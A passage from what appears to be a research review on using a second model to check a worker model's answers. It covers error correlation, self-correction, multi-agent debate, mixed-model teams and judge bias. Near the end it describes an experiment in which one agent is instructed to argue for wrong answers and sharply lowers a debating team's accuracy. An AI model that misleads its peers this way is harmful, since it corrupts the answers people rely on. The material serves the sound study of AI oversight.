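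*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tests repair separately from error detection by telling models which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong. Two models then corrected only about 17% of these answers and a third corrected 37%, while guessing at random among the remaining options would have corrected 33%. A moderator that can only report that an answer is wrong may therefore achieve little, even if it is always right.

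### When worker and moderator make the same mistake

A moderator may check an answer by solving the task itself and comparing results. Its catch rate and false alarm rate then depend on how much its errors overlap with the worker's.

Suppose the worker and the moderator each miss 20 of 100 tasks, and the moderator disputes the worker's answer whenever its own is different. Assume too that when both miss a task, they give the same wrong answer, so the moderator approves it. The usual measure of overlap is the error correlation $\rho$. If both models miss a share $q$ of the tasks, and $j$ is the share that both miss, then

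$$\rho = \frac{j - q^2}{q(1-q)}$$

The correlation between the models' misses is 0 when they coincide only as often as chance predicts, and 1 when the models always miss the same tasks. If each model misses 20% of tasks ($q = 0.2$), a correlation of 0.75 means 16 shared misses per 100 tasks, and a correlation of 0 means four.

| Error correlation | Both wrong, no dispute | Wrong answers disputed | Right answers disputed | Both right |
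|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 76 |
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

Reducing the correlation to 0 raises the catch rate from 20% to 80%, but also the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%. If the harness always adopts the moderator's answer, it fixes 16 answers and spoils 16, so accuracy stays at 80%. Settling each dispute by coin toss gives the same accuracy on average.

A more different moderator therefore produces more disputes of both kinds, and the pair gains only if it can settle them better than chance. With $u$ disputes of each kind, and a probability $a$ of settling a dispute correctly, accuracy in percent is

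$$80 + u(2a - 1)$$

A test that always identifies the right answer raises the pair's accuracy to 84% at the high correlation and 96% at the low one. A judge that is right 75% of the time raises it to 82% and 88%. But if the judge is right only 40% of the time, accuracy falls to 79.2% and 76.8%, with the larger drop coming from the more different moderator.

A test, a source or another judge can settle disagreements between the worker and the moderator, but it has to be reliable on the disputed tasks, which are probably harder than average. If the moderator is more accurate than the worker, the harness can always adopt the moderator's answer, but then the moderator might as well do the tasks alone.

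*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much accuracy can depend on choosing well between models' conflicting answers. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong option often won the vote.

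Voting can still help when the overlap is smaller. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently and found that the programs failed together more often than they would have by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures were independent. Even so, combining three programs by majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

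### When checking is easier than solving

A moderator can sometimes check an answer without solving the task again. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A moderator can also run a test without knowing how to write the code, or open a cited page to see whether it supports a claim. It can reject an answer after finding one flaw, whereas the worker has to get every part right. On such tasks, a moderator no more capable than the worker can have a high catch rate with few false alarms.

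This advantage disappears when checking requires the same knowledge or judgment as solving. Without a source, a moderator can check a date that the worker recalled only by recalling it again. Confirming that something is absent is also hard. To be sure that a program has no security hole, a reviewer must search as thoroughly as its author should have. And if the worker and moderator misread the request in the same way, even a careful moderator will approve an answer that fits the misreading.

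*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a test on questions about medical images, where checking an answer may require interpreting the image again. Six models checked wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. All six accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, even after allowing for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing the errors were. A model that misreads an image will probably misread it again when checking.

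Polat and colleagues also had models critique their own chemistry answers without tools. For formation energies, the models corrected 35 wrong answers but changed 55 right ones to wrong ones, and the error rate rose from 31% to 38%.

Even an external source can mislead a moderator if it is the wrong reference. The same researchers compared the models' figures for band gap, an electronic property of materials, with a database of calculated values. The comparison flagged 116 figures as errors, but 107 were correct experimental values, which differ systematically from calculated ones. A moderator relying on that database would have sent back those 107 correct figures.

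Some kinds of error are harder to catch than others. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the strongest reviewer from another model caught 58% of factual errors, but no reviewer caught more than 31% of errors that depended on operational context.

A moderator that knows little more than the worker may give no useful signal. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tests a method in which one model reads another's answer and its disagreement serves as a warning. The method worked for several pairs of models from different families. But when a Qwen model checked the trivia answers of a Mistral model with nearly equal accuracy, the method scored 0.42 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance.

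### How much models' errors overlap

One measure of shared error is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated this rate from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

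This measure indicates how often a moderator that re-solves the task would miss an error when both models are wrong. The worked example above assumed 100%, but a real moderator would dispute some of these wrong answers. The measure doesn't cover how often both models are wrong.

Error consistency does. It counts the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, $c_{obs}$, and corrects for the share expected by chance, $c_{exp}$:

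$$k = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

In the example with 16 shared misses, $c_{obs}$ is 0.92 and $c_{exp}$ is 0.68, so $k$ is 0.75, the same as the error correlation.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two models that are always wrong in different ways would have perfect error consistency. They propose a measure called CAPA, which counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option. If models 1 and 2 give option $o$ the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$, their observed agreement on a question is

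$$\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

CAPA averages this over all questions and applies the same correction for chance. It is more relevant to a moderator because two agents that give different wrong answers end up in a dispute.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues also found more agreement on errors among accurate models, even after accounting for developer and architecture.

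Judges tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them in this way. Across nine judges, Goel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received. The correlation weakened but remained after they controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%).

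Several 2026 papers directly measured the error correlation among models acting as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested models on whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers models that judge product labels in online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two replies.

| Judges compared | Mean error correlation | Source |
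|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | Kohli |
| Same family | 0.53 | *SynthAVE* |
| Different families | 0.34 | *SynthAVE* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Frontier models from different developers | 0.42 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Three Gemini models | 0.40 | Hossain and colleagues |
| A frontier model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | Hossain and colleagues |

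The judges in the fourth row were 91% to 93% accurate. At 92% accuracy, each model makes about eight errors per 100 questions, and a correlation of 0.56 means that two models make about five of those errors on the same questions. Because each question has only two replies to choose from, two models that both get it wrong always choose the same wrong answer. If one of these models moderated another by re-solving the task, it would approve about five of the worker's eight errors and dispute the other three, but it would also dispute about three right answers.

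The open-weight judges were only 66% accurate on average, compared with 89% for the frontier models, so the 0.07 in the last row is less attractive than it looks. By similar arithmetic, a moderator like these judges would probably dispute about six of a frontier worker's 11 wrong answers and 29 of its 89 right ones.

Choosing a moderator from another developer is a weak safeguard. It made a clear difference in *SynthAVE* but almost none among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested. In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by only 2 to 7 percentage points.

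The overlap also doesn't arise only because some questions are hard for every model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between frontier models barely changed on their main dataset. They could not identify the cause.

Models choose the same wrong answers partly because some wrong options are tempting. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how many errors each pair of models would share by chance, based on how often other models chose the same wrong answers. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more errors than this on average. The excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing differed most, as measured by how poorly their texts compressed together. This correction helps show what two models have in common, but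 it leaves out part of the problem for a moderator, because an error that both models make gets through even if most other models would make it too.

Shared errors also make approval weaker evidence than it seems. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. However, the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

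*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of top models gave different answers to 16% to 38% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. A moderator that re-solved these questions would dispute many answers, and the harness would need a way to settle those disputes.

### A theory of why similar agents reinforce each other

So far, each model has formed its answer independently. In *Multi-LLM Debate* (NeurIPS 2024), Estornell and Liu analyse multi-agent debate, in which the agents' answers influence each other. Their theory also applies in part to a moderator that reads the worker's answer before forming its own.

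They assume that a model answers by first inferring a "concept", roughly an idea of what the task is about, and that its answer depends only on this concept and the model's own parameters. The task and the other agents' replies affect the answer only by changing which concept the model infers. Let $x$ be the task, $\theta$ a concept, $\phi_i$ the parameters of agent $i$, and $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ the replies from the last round. The probability that agent $i$ next gives the reply $z$ is then proportional to

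$$\sum_{\theta} P(z \mid \theta, \phi_i)\,P(x \mid \theta, \phi_i)\,P(\theta \mid \phi_i) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta, \phi_i)$$

The first three factors describe what the agent would do alone. The product at the end represents the influence of the replies. Each reply makes the concepts that fit it more likely.

Suppose an agent has to call a library function and favours the current rule over an outdated one by 4 to 1. A reply that uses the outdated rule is three times as likely if that rule is correct as it is if the current rule is correct. After one such reply, the odds are 4 to 3 and the agent still prefers the current rule. After two, they are 4 to 9 and it switches. If both replies came from copies of one model with the same outdated training data, the second added almost no information, but this calculation counts it as much as the first.

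Estornell and Liu derive three main results from this:

- If all agents are identical, the probability that the most likely concept stays the same from one round to the next approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. More copies make the debate more static.
- If many replies point to the same concept, that concept alone determines the next answer as their number grows, and both the task and the dissenting replies lose their influence.
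- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate. An agent has a misconception if a wrong concept seems to it a better explanation than the true one for more than half of the tasks that the true concept generates.

The first two results are limits for large numbers of agents, so they don't establish that a pair will get stuck. The model also has no tools, whereas a moderator that runs a test brings in evidence that none of the replies contain. Nobody can observe the concepts directly, so the researchers used numerical representations of the replies' meaning instead.

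Their experiments partly support the theory. Models became more likely to repeat a particular answer as the experimenters raised the number of replies, out of 11, that gave it. However, debate among six copies of one model still beat a single copy in 15 of 16 comparisons. On arithmetic problems, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 53% to 88%. Identical agents can therefore correct each other when their mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, as slips in arithmetic often do. The theory raises more concern about mistakes that come from training, because every copy tends to repeat them.

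The formula suggests that a moderator should solve the task before reading the worker's answer, so that the answer cannot influence its first attempt. It does not imply that every different model will make a better partner. In ordinary debate, none of the mixed groups that Estornell and Liu tested did better than six copies of the group's stronger model.

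## Experiments comparing self-review with review by another model

In Tanveer's experiment with olympiad problems, review by gpt-oss-20b raised the worker's score more than self-review did, while review by Llama-3.1-8B did not help. Review by another model can therefore work better or worse than self-review, although gpt-oss-20b may have done better by chance or because it is better at mathematics.

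In most other experiments, several models debate or split a task into roles. These experiments are less directly relevant to moderation, but they cover more tasks and more combinations of models.

### Four controls

A pair of agents uses more computation than one agent, and one of the two may be the better model. Either fact can raise accuracy even if the review itself is useless. Four controls help to separate these causes:

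- With an equal computing budget, the worker alone gets as many tokens as the pair uses. It can spend them on one long answer or on several attempts.
- The best single model in the pair answers alone. If it scores higher than the pair, the other model is a burden.
- A same-model reviewer shows how much a second look adds when the two agents do not differ.
- In a majority vote, the worker answers several times independently and the most common answer wins. No agent reviews anything, so a reviewer that costs as much as the vote should beat it.

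Debate looks less useful in studies that apply these controls. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li found that a majority vote over the agents' first answers accounts for most of the gain credited to debate. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave every system the same cap on reasoning tokens, and a single model call matched or beat five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. The multi-agent designs became competitive only when the researchers heavily corrupted the source text.

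Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) found that debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than voting when both used the same amount of compute, but the difference was within the margin of error. They also found that a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model beat every arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

### A model reviewing its own answers

The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023). As Pavlíček and colleagues summarise it, models that reviewed their own answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones at least as often as they corrected wrong ones. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research and found no fair demonstration that models can correct themselves unaided on general tasks, except where checking an answer is much easier than producing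 it.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, appear to show the opposite. Ten copies of one small model answered each question and then revised their answers twice, under one of three conditions:

- In self-correction, each copy received its own previous answer and nothing from the others.
- In debate, it also received the answers of the other nine copies, with short reasons.
- In a control for the effect of a longer prompt, it received reasoning about unrelated problems.

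All three conditions ended with a vote among the ten copies. GSM-Hard contains school word problems with unusually large numbers. MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions on college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and each of the other rows is based on 100 questions. The researchers ran each test three times.

| Task and model | One answer | Self-correction | Unrelated text | Debate | Tokens per question, self-correction | Tokens per question, debate |
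|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% | 5,396 | 18,240 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% | 10,707 | 23,816 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 5,335 | 17,809 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% | 6,170 | 17,401 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 12,831 | 28,631 |
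| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% | 7,009 | 18,723 |

Self-correction beat a single answer in every row, and the final vote cannot account for the whole gain. Before any revision, at least one of the ten Qwen agents was right on only 39.7% of the GSM-Hard problems. A vote over the first answers could therefore have scored at most 39.7%, so the revisions must have added at least 21 points.

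However, the first answers were probably rushed, because the first prompt told the model to be concise and use at most four lines. A single Qwen agent scored 43.5% when it was given more room and told to double-check its calculations. On GSM-Hard, Qwen and Llama agents that read about unrelated problems also improved about as much as those that saw only their own answers, though Ministral agents improved far less. For Qwen and Llama, much of the gain may therefore have come from trying the problem again rather than from finding a particular fault in the first attempt.

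The set-up resembles review in a fresh conversation. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's self-correction prompts averaged about 100 tokens, including the problem, which is too short to include much of the model's earlier reasoning. The agents probably saw their previous answer without the argument that led to it.

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, may gain less from a review of their answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran one such model, Qwen3-8B-think, on 100 questions from each task. A vote over ten first answers scored 73.0% on GSM-Hard and 86.0% on MMLU-Hard, and self-correction raised these scores to 73.6% and 87.0%. Perhaps the model had already done most of its checking before it gave its first answer.

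Results from one small model are weak evidence about frontier models. In *SIRIS*, self-review clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol but barely helped GPT-5.6 Terra, so the benefit varies even among current models.

A fresh conversation also doesn't make a model's second opinion independent. In an earlier experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters judged 100 factual claims. The model then examined the claims again in separate calls that did not include its first verdict. It reached a second verdict on 50 claims, and 43 of these matched the first. Of the 50 second verdicts, 22 were wrong, all on claims the model had also got wrong the first time.

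### Debate among copies of one model

In the experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, debate did worse than self-correction in all six rows of the table, although Llama's differences were small enough to be due to chance. Debate also used roughly two to three and a half times as many tokens, mostly as input. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's agents produced about the same amount of text under both conditions but processed 15,812 prompt tokens per problem under debate, compared with 3,060 under self-correction.

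Ministral scored lower in the GSM-Hard debates than it did with a single answer. A vote over its first answers was right on 27.7% of the problems, but accuracy fell to 18.3% after one exchange. By the last round, an agent that held the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading its peers' responses.

Qwen's case is less obvious because its agents corrected more answers than they spoiled. On GSM-Hard, debate turned 18.8% of wrong answers into right ones and 6.9% of right answers into wrong ones, but self-correction still did slightly better. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity, since 73.4% of the agents gave the answer that had been most common among their peers in the previous round. But the definition in their appendices counts agents that already held that answer, so the figure overstates how many conformed. Better evidence of conformity is that agreement within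 the team reached 83.5% under debate and 73.0% under self-correction, although debate was no more accurate.

Neither self-correction nor debate compares well with a single agent when token use is taken into account. A single Qwen agent with room for a careful answer scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard using 619 tokens. Ten self-correcting copies used ten times as many tokens to reach the same score, and debate scored six points lower with 17,401. On GSM-Hard, self-correction scored far higher than the careful single answer for Qwen and Ministral, so the extra computation did help there. A vote over 30 independent answers would have been a useful further control, since each team of ten produced 30 answers over its three rounds.

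With the reasoning model, debate scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard, compared with 87.0% for self-correction, but debate scored slightly lower than self-correction on GSM-Hard. With 100 questions, neither difference is reliable.

### Teams of different models

Bertalanič and Fortuna also put five copies each of two models in one team. After debate, the team of Qwen and Llama scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard, compared with 58.8% for an all-Qwen team and 39.3% for an all-Llama team. This looks like evidence against mixing models, although Llama's weaker performance explains part of the 25-point gap between the mixed team and the all-Qwen team. A score halfway between the two single-model teams would be about 49%, which accounts for 10 of those points.

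The mixed team scored only 35.0% when its members revised alone, so the debate did not cause the rest either. The team was already behind in the first round, when at least one of its ten agents was right on just 19.3% of the problems, compared with 39.7% for ten copies of Qwen and 45.3% for ten copies of Llama. Its five Qwen agents alone should have done better than 19.3%, since a single Qwen answer was right 25.6% of the time. The runs were therefore probably not comparable, perhaps because the questions differed or the set-up was faulty, and the 33.7% should carry little weight.

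The same team's result on MMLU-Hard has no such anomaly. It scored 48.3% after debate, compared with 60.7% for the all-Qwen team and 45.0% for the all-Llama team. The midpoint of those two scores is about 53%, so having Llama as the weaker partner could account for most of the gap between this team and the all-Qwen team.

The one striking success was the pairing of Llama with Ministral on GSM-Hard, which scored 62.0% after debate, compared with 39.3% for the all-Llama team and 20.7% for the all-Ministral team. But on MMLU-Hard the mixed pair scored 48.0%, well below the all-Ministral team's 62.0%. The samples were small, and the results do not show why mixing models helped so much on one task and hurt on the other.

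*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed and same-model teams more broadly, using three forms of debate. In LLM Debate, agents share their answers and revise them. DMAD gives each agent a different method of reasoning, such as writing a program. Div-MAD makes one agent argue against another. The mixed teams used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The figures below are average accuracies over three datasets of each type.

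| Form of debate | Questions | Worst same-model team | Mixed team | Best same-model team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Debate | Text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| DMAD | Text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Div-MAD | Text | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| LLM Debate | Text and images | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
| DMAD | Text and images | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| Div-MAD | Text and images | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |

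The mixed team beat the best same-model team only once, in the last row, where both scored far below the other forms of debate on the same questions. But a developer can't know which same-model team is best without testing them. If that isn't possible, a mixed team is a reasonable hedge, because in every row it scored much closer to the best same-model team than to the worst.

Li and colleagues also included a majority vote among copies of one model. Across five models answering text questions, LLM Debate's average score ranged from 0.2 points below to 1.3 points above that of a vote over five answers. Debate probably used more compute, since three agents answering over two rounds produce six answers and also have to read one another's. The study did not test a simple vote among three different models.

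*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023), a round-table discussion among models from different families, provided early evidence in favour of mixing models. Pavlíček and colleagues report that using several models contributed the largest gain and that debate among copies of one model was not effective. The small gains and losses in later studies suggest that the benefit of mixing depends on which models take part.

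Mixing models raised accuracy in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* by Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026). They had three copies of Llama-3.1-70B debate 262 hard problems from the MATH benchmark over five rounds, and then replaced one copy with gpt-oss-120b. By the last round, accuracy was 71% with gpt-oss-120b and 42% without it.

The researchers also tracked what happened when agents first read one another's answers. In the all-Llama team, agents changed 12.3% of their answers, and 89% of the new answers were wrong. With the newcomer present, agents changed 42.2% of their answers, and 35% of the new answers were wrong. The 89% includes switches from one wrong answer to another, so not all of those changes lost a right answer.

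As a share of all answers, changes to a right answer rose from 1.3% to 27.3%, and changes to a wrong answer rose from 11.0% to 14.8%. The new agent therefore caused many more corrections, but it did not make the other agents less likely to adopt a wrong answer.

The benefit was smaller with other groups of models. When gpt-oss-120b joined two copies of GPT-4.1, the share of changed answers that were wrong fell from 74% to 59%. On easier arithmetic problems, the share fell from 84% to 75% when a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model joined two 1-billion-parameter Llama models.

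Nilayam and colleagues present this as a benefit of using different models, but in both tests with Llama models, the added model was also larger than they were. A strong model would probably have the same effect whatever its family. Separating the two explanations would require adding a different model that is no better than the rest, or a better model from the same family.

### When the reviewer is stronger

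The reviewer's strength also affects whether review helps. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested teams in which different models fill roles such as planner and executor. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a pilot from this work that added a verifier to check the plan. The team improved when the stronger of two models verified the weaker one's plan, and it got worse when the two swapped roles. Giving one model all three roles brought no gain.

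The pilot used one benchmark and two models from different vendors, so it could not separate the effect of model strength from that of model family. Other evidence points to strength. In a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, also summarised by Pavlíček and colleagues, each of 15 models both wrote and checked answers. A checker's accuracy rose with its own ability to solve the problem. Strong models' errors were much harder to detect, and a strong checker could bring a weak model's answers close to the level of a better model's.

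Feng and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied how to tell when a model should decline to answer. Weak models benefited more from other models' feedback than from their own feedback given in another persona, but the strongest model tested benefited more from its own. A strong model may have little to learn from weaker reviewers, even if they make different mistakes.

A stronger reviewer could do the task alone, so the main reason to pair it with a weaker worker is lower cost. Dong and colleagues report that teams that mixed models were up to 44% more accurate than same-model teams of equal cost, or matched the strongest same-model team at as little as a twelfth of its cost per task. These figures are best cases, and the savings come partly from dividing up the work, so the figures don't measure how much a reviewer adds.

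### Fact-checking with fixed evidence

The fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues has the most complete set of controls among the experiments in this section that give a second check authority over an answer. It used 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. For each claim, every system received the same passages and could not search for more, so a reviewer could add judgment but no new information. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

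A single judge simply read the passages and gave a verdict. The second check was a procedure that the researchers call a Tribunal:

1. Two proposers, called the advocate and the challenger, separately select quotations that support or refute the claim.
2. Ordinary code confirms that each quotation appears in the passages.
3. An auditor decides what each quotation shows, without seeing what the proposer thought it showed.
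4. The code accepts a finding if the auditor agrees with the proposer and no further rule blocks it, and derives a verdict from the accepted findings. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains.

The Tribunal does not see the judge's verdict, but its own verdict replaces the judge's unless it abstains. It therefore acts as a moderator that can overrule a finished answer.

The researchers first tested the judges alone. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters (9B) was right on 186 of the 300 claims. The 27-billion version (27B) was right on 156, Gemma 4 31B on 157 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B on 99. When Qwen 27B decided for or against a claim, it was right slightly more often than Qwen 9B, but it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for Qwen 9B.

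One claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage reported the attack and the prison sentences but didn't name the men. The small model classified the claim as supported, as the fact-checkers had, while the 27B and Gemma models classified the evidence as insufficient. The researchers had developed their prompts with the small model, and this may have given it an advantage.

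They then varied the models inside the Tribunal. In the table, "repaired" counts wrong verdicts that the Tribunal replaced with right ones, and "spoiled" counts the reverse.

| Judge and proposers | Auditor | Right before | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 186 | 16 | 7 | 195 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 186 | 18 | 7 | 197 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 156 | 28 | 8 | 176 |
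| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 156 | 37 | 7 | 186 |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | 156 | 27 | 6 | 177 |
| Qwen 27B, with Nemotron as challenger | Gemma 31B | 156 | 28 | 8 | 176 |

Review by the same model helped in both cases, and changing the auditor made little difference. With the small judge, the larger auditor produced two more correct verdicts than self-review. With the 27B judge, Gemma produced one more and the small Qwen auditor ten more. None of these differences is statistically clear, but the study could not reliably detect differences below about four to five points between such similar arrangements, so it does not rule out an advantage for a different auditor.

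The other controls also limit the case for the Tribunal. A majority vote over five verdicts from the small judge was right on 196 claims, as good as the Tribunal with a similar number of tokens. The researchers did not run such a vote for the 27B judge, so it is unknown how much of its larger gains repetition alone would have produced. The 27B judge did best with the small model as auditor, reaching 186 right verdicts, but the small model alone reached the same number with less than a fifth of the tokens.

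The table also gives the rates needed for the accuracy formula in "When a second check raises accuracy". The Tribunals repaired 14% to 26% of wrong verdicts and spoiled 3.8% to 5.1% of right ones. If these rates held, review would stop helping once the judge was right on about 79% to 85% of the claims, depending on the arrangement. The judges in this study were right on at most 62%, well below that range.

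Choosing a model from a different family did not make the errors more independent. Error consistency between the judges was 0.78 for Qwen 27B and Gemma, but only 0.52 for the two sizes of Qwen. The two larger models both tended not to decide, so they made similar errors. The small Qwen auditor worked well with the 27B judge because it tended to decide cases where the judge did not.

The auditor had much more influence on the outcome than the proposers. Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models proposed the quotations. Agreement fell to between 72% and 75% when the proposers stayed the same and the auditor's size changed. Nemotron, by far the weakest judge, did no visible harm as a proposer. A developer who can choose only one model carefully should therefore probably choose the one that decides which findings count, based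 on its record at that task.

A cautious auditor has advantages that the main test does not show. In another condition, the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, so abstaining was usually the sensible response. The all-9B Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims, and replacing its auditor with the 27B model reduced that number to 25.

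One of these claims was that a year of vegan eating saves 365 animals. The passages mentioned an unrelated prank website called React 365. Both 9B proposers quoted this mention as refuting the claim. The 9B auditor agreed, but the 27B auditor did not. The code could confirm that the quotation was genuine but could not detect that it was about something else.

### From debate to a moderator with authority

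The results of debate experiments apply best to moderator agents when they concern mistakes that the models share. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and found that in 65% of them the agents had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions. A moderator's authority over the worker does not help when both hold the same wrong assumption.

In another 17% of failures, an agent had given the right answer but the final step did not select it. A moderator with the final say might rescue some of these. In the debates run by Bertalanič and Fortuna, the right answer was still among the ten agents' answers but lost the vote on 5.7% to 32.3% of questions, depending on the model and task. A perfect selector could have added at most this much, and the figure is inflated on multiple-choice tests, where one of ten agents can easily pick the right option by luck. A real moderator may also choose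 badly. Liang and colleagues (2024), as cited by Pavlíček and colleagues, found that a judge can favour a debater that runs on the judge's own model.

Results about weaker partners in voting teams apply less well to moderators. Five copies of a weak model in such a team have half the votes on every question, whereas a weak moderator affects the answer only when it objects. It may miss most errors and still do little damage, as Llama-3.1-8B did in Tanveer's experiment. A weak moderator that objects often is more dangerous, especially if the worker has to obey it.

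In both arrangements, an agent may give up a right answer under pressure. Seeing a few peers was enough for this to happen in experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, where Qwen agents that saw only two of the other nine were almost as likely to give the most common answer on GSM-Hard as those that saw all nine.

Nilayam and colleagues also instructed the gpt-oss-120b newcomer to argue for a wrong answer. Final accuracy fell to 22%, about half the all-Llama team's, even though the newcomer could only try to persuade the other agents. If it had been a moderator with a binding veto, they could not have kept their right answers by ignoring it.

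A moderator that first reads the worker's confident conclusion is less able to disagree with it. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which an earlier score in the prompt pulled a judge's own score towards it, even when the prompt included an instruction to ignore the earlier score. For this reason, Pavlíček and colleagues do not show their auditor the proposer's interpretation of a quotation.

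In almost all of these experiments, the models answer single questions from memory or from a fixed text. A moderator of a working agent can run a test, look at a file or stop the run before a mistake spreads, and debate experiments do not measure how much these actions help.

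## Experiments that give the same model different characters

A character can change what a model attends to, how readily it objects and the tone of its comments, but not the knowledge and habits it acquired in training. A character can also lead the model to use knowledge it otherwise would not. For example, a reviewer told to check the units in a calculation may find a mistake that it would have missed without the instruction.

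Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and asked them questions about facts and opinions. As a control, they used 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". For every model and dataset, behaviour varied more between personas than between paraphrases, but this does not mean that personas made the models more accurate.

### Identity, temperament and task

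An expert identity assigns the model a profession or position, such as chemist or, in Anthropic's Project Vend, chief executive (see "Reports from deployed systems"). A temperament, such as sceptical or agreeable, affects how readily the model accepts what it reviews. A task role, such as "list unsupported claims", defines what the model should produce. The auditor in the fixed-evidence study by Pavlíček and colleagues had a task role because it had to state what each quotation showed.

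An identity might help a moderator by bringing out specialist knowledge, if the model has any. A temperament should mostly change how much doubt the model needs before it objects, and a task role directs it to particular evidence. Many prompts combine all three, which makes it unclear which part caused a good result.

### Expert identities and factual accuracy

In an early test of personas, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, 2023) asked models from four families 2,410 factual questions. Adding a persona to the instructions did not improve accuracy.

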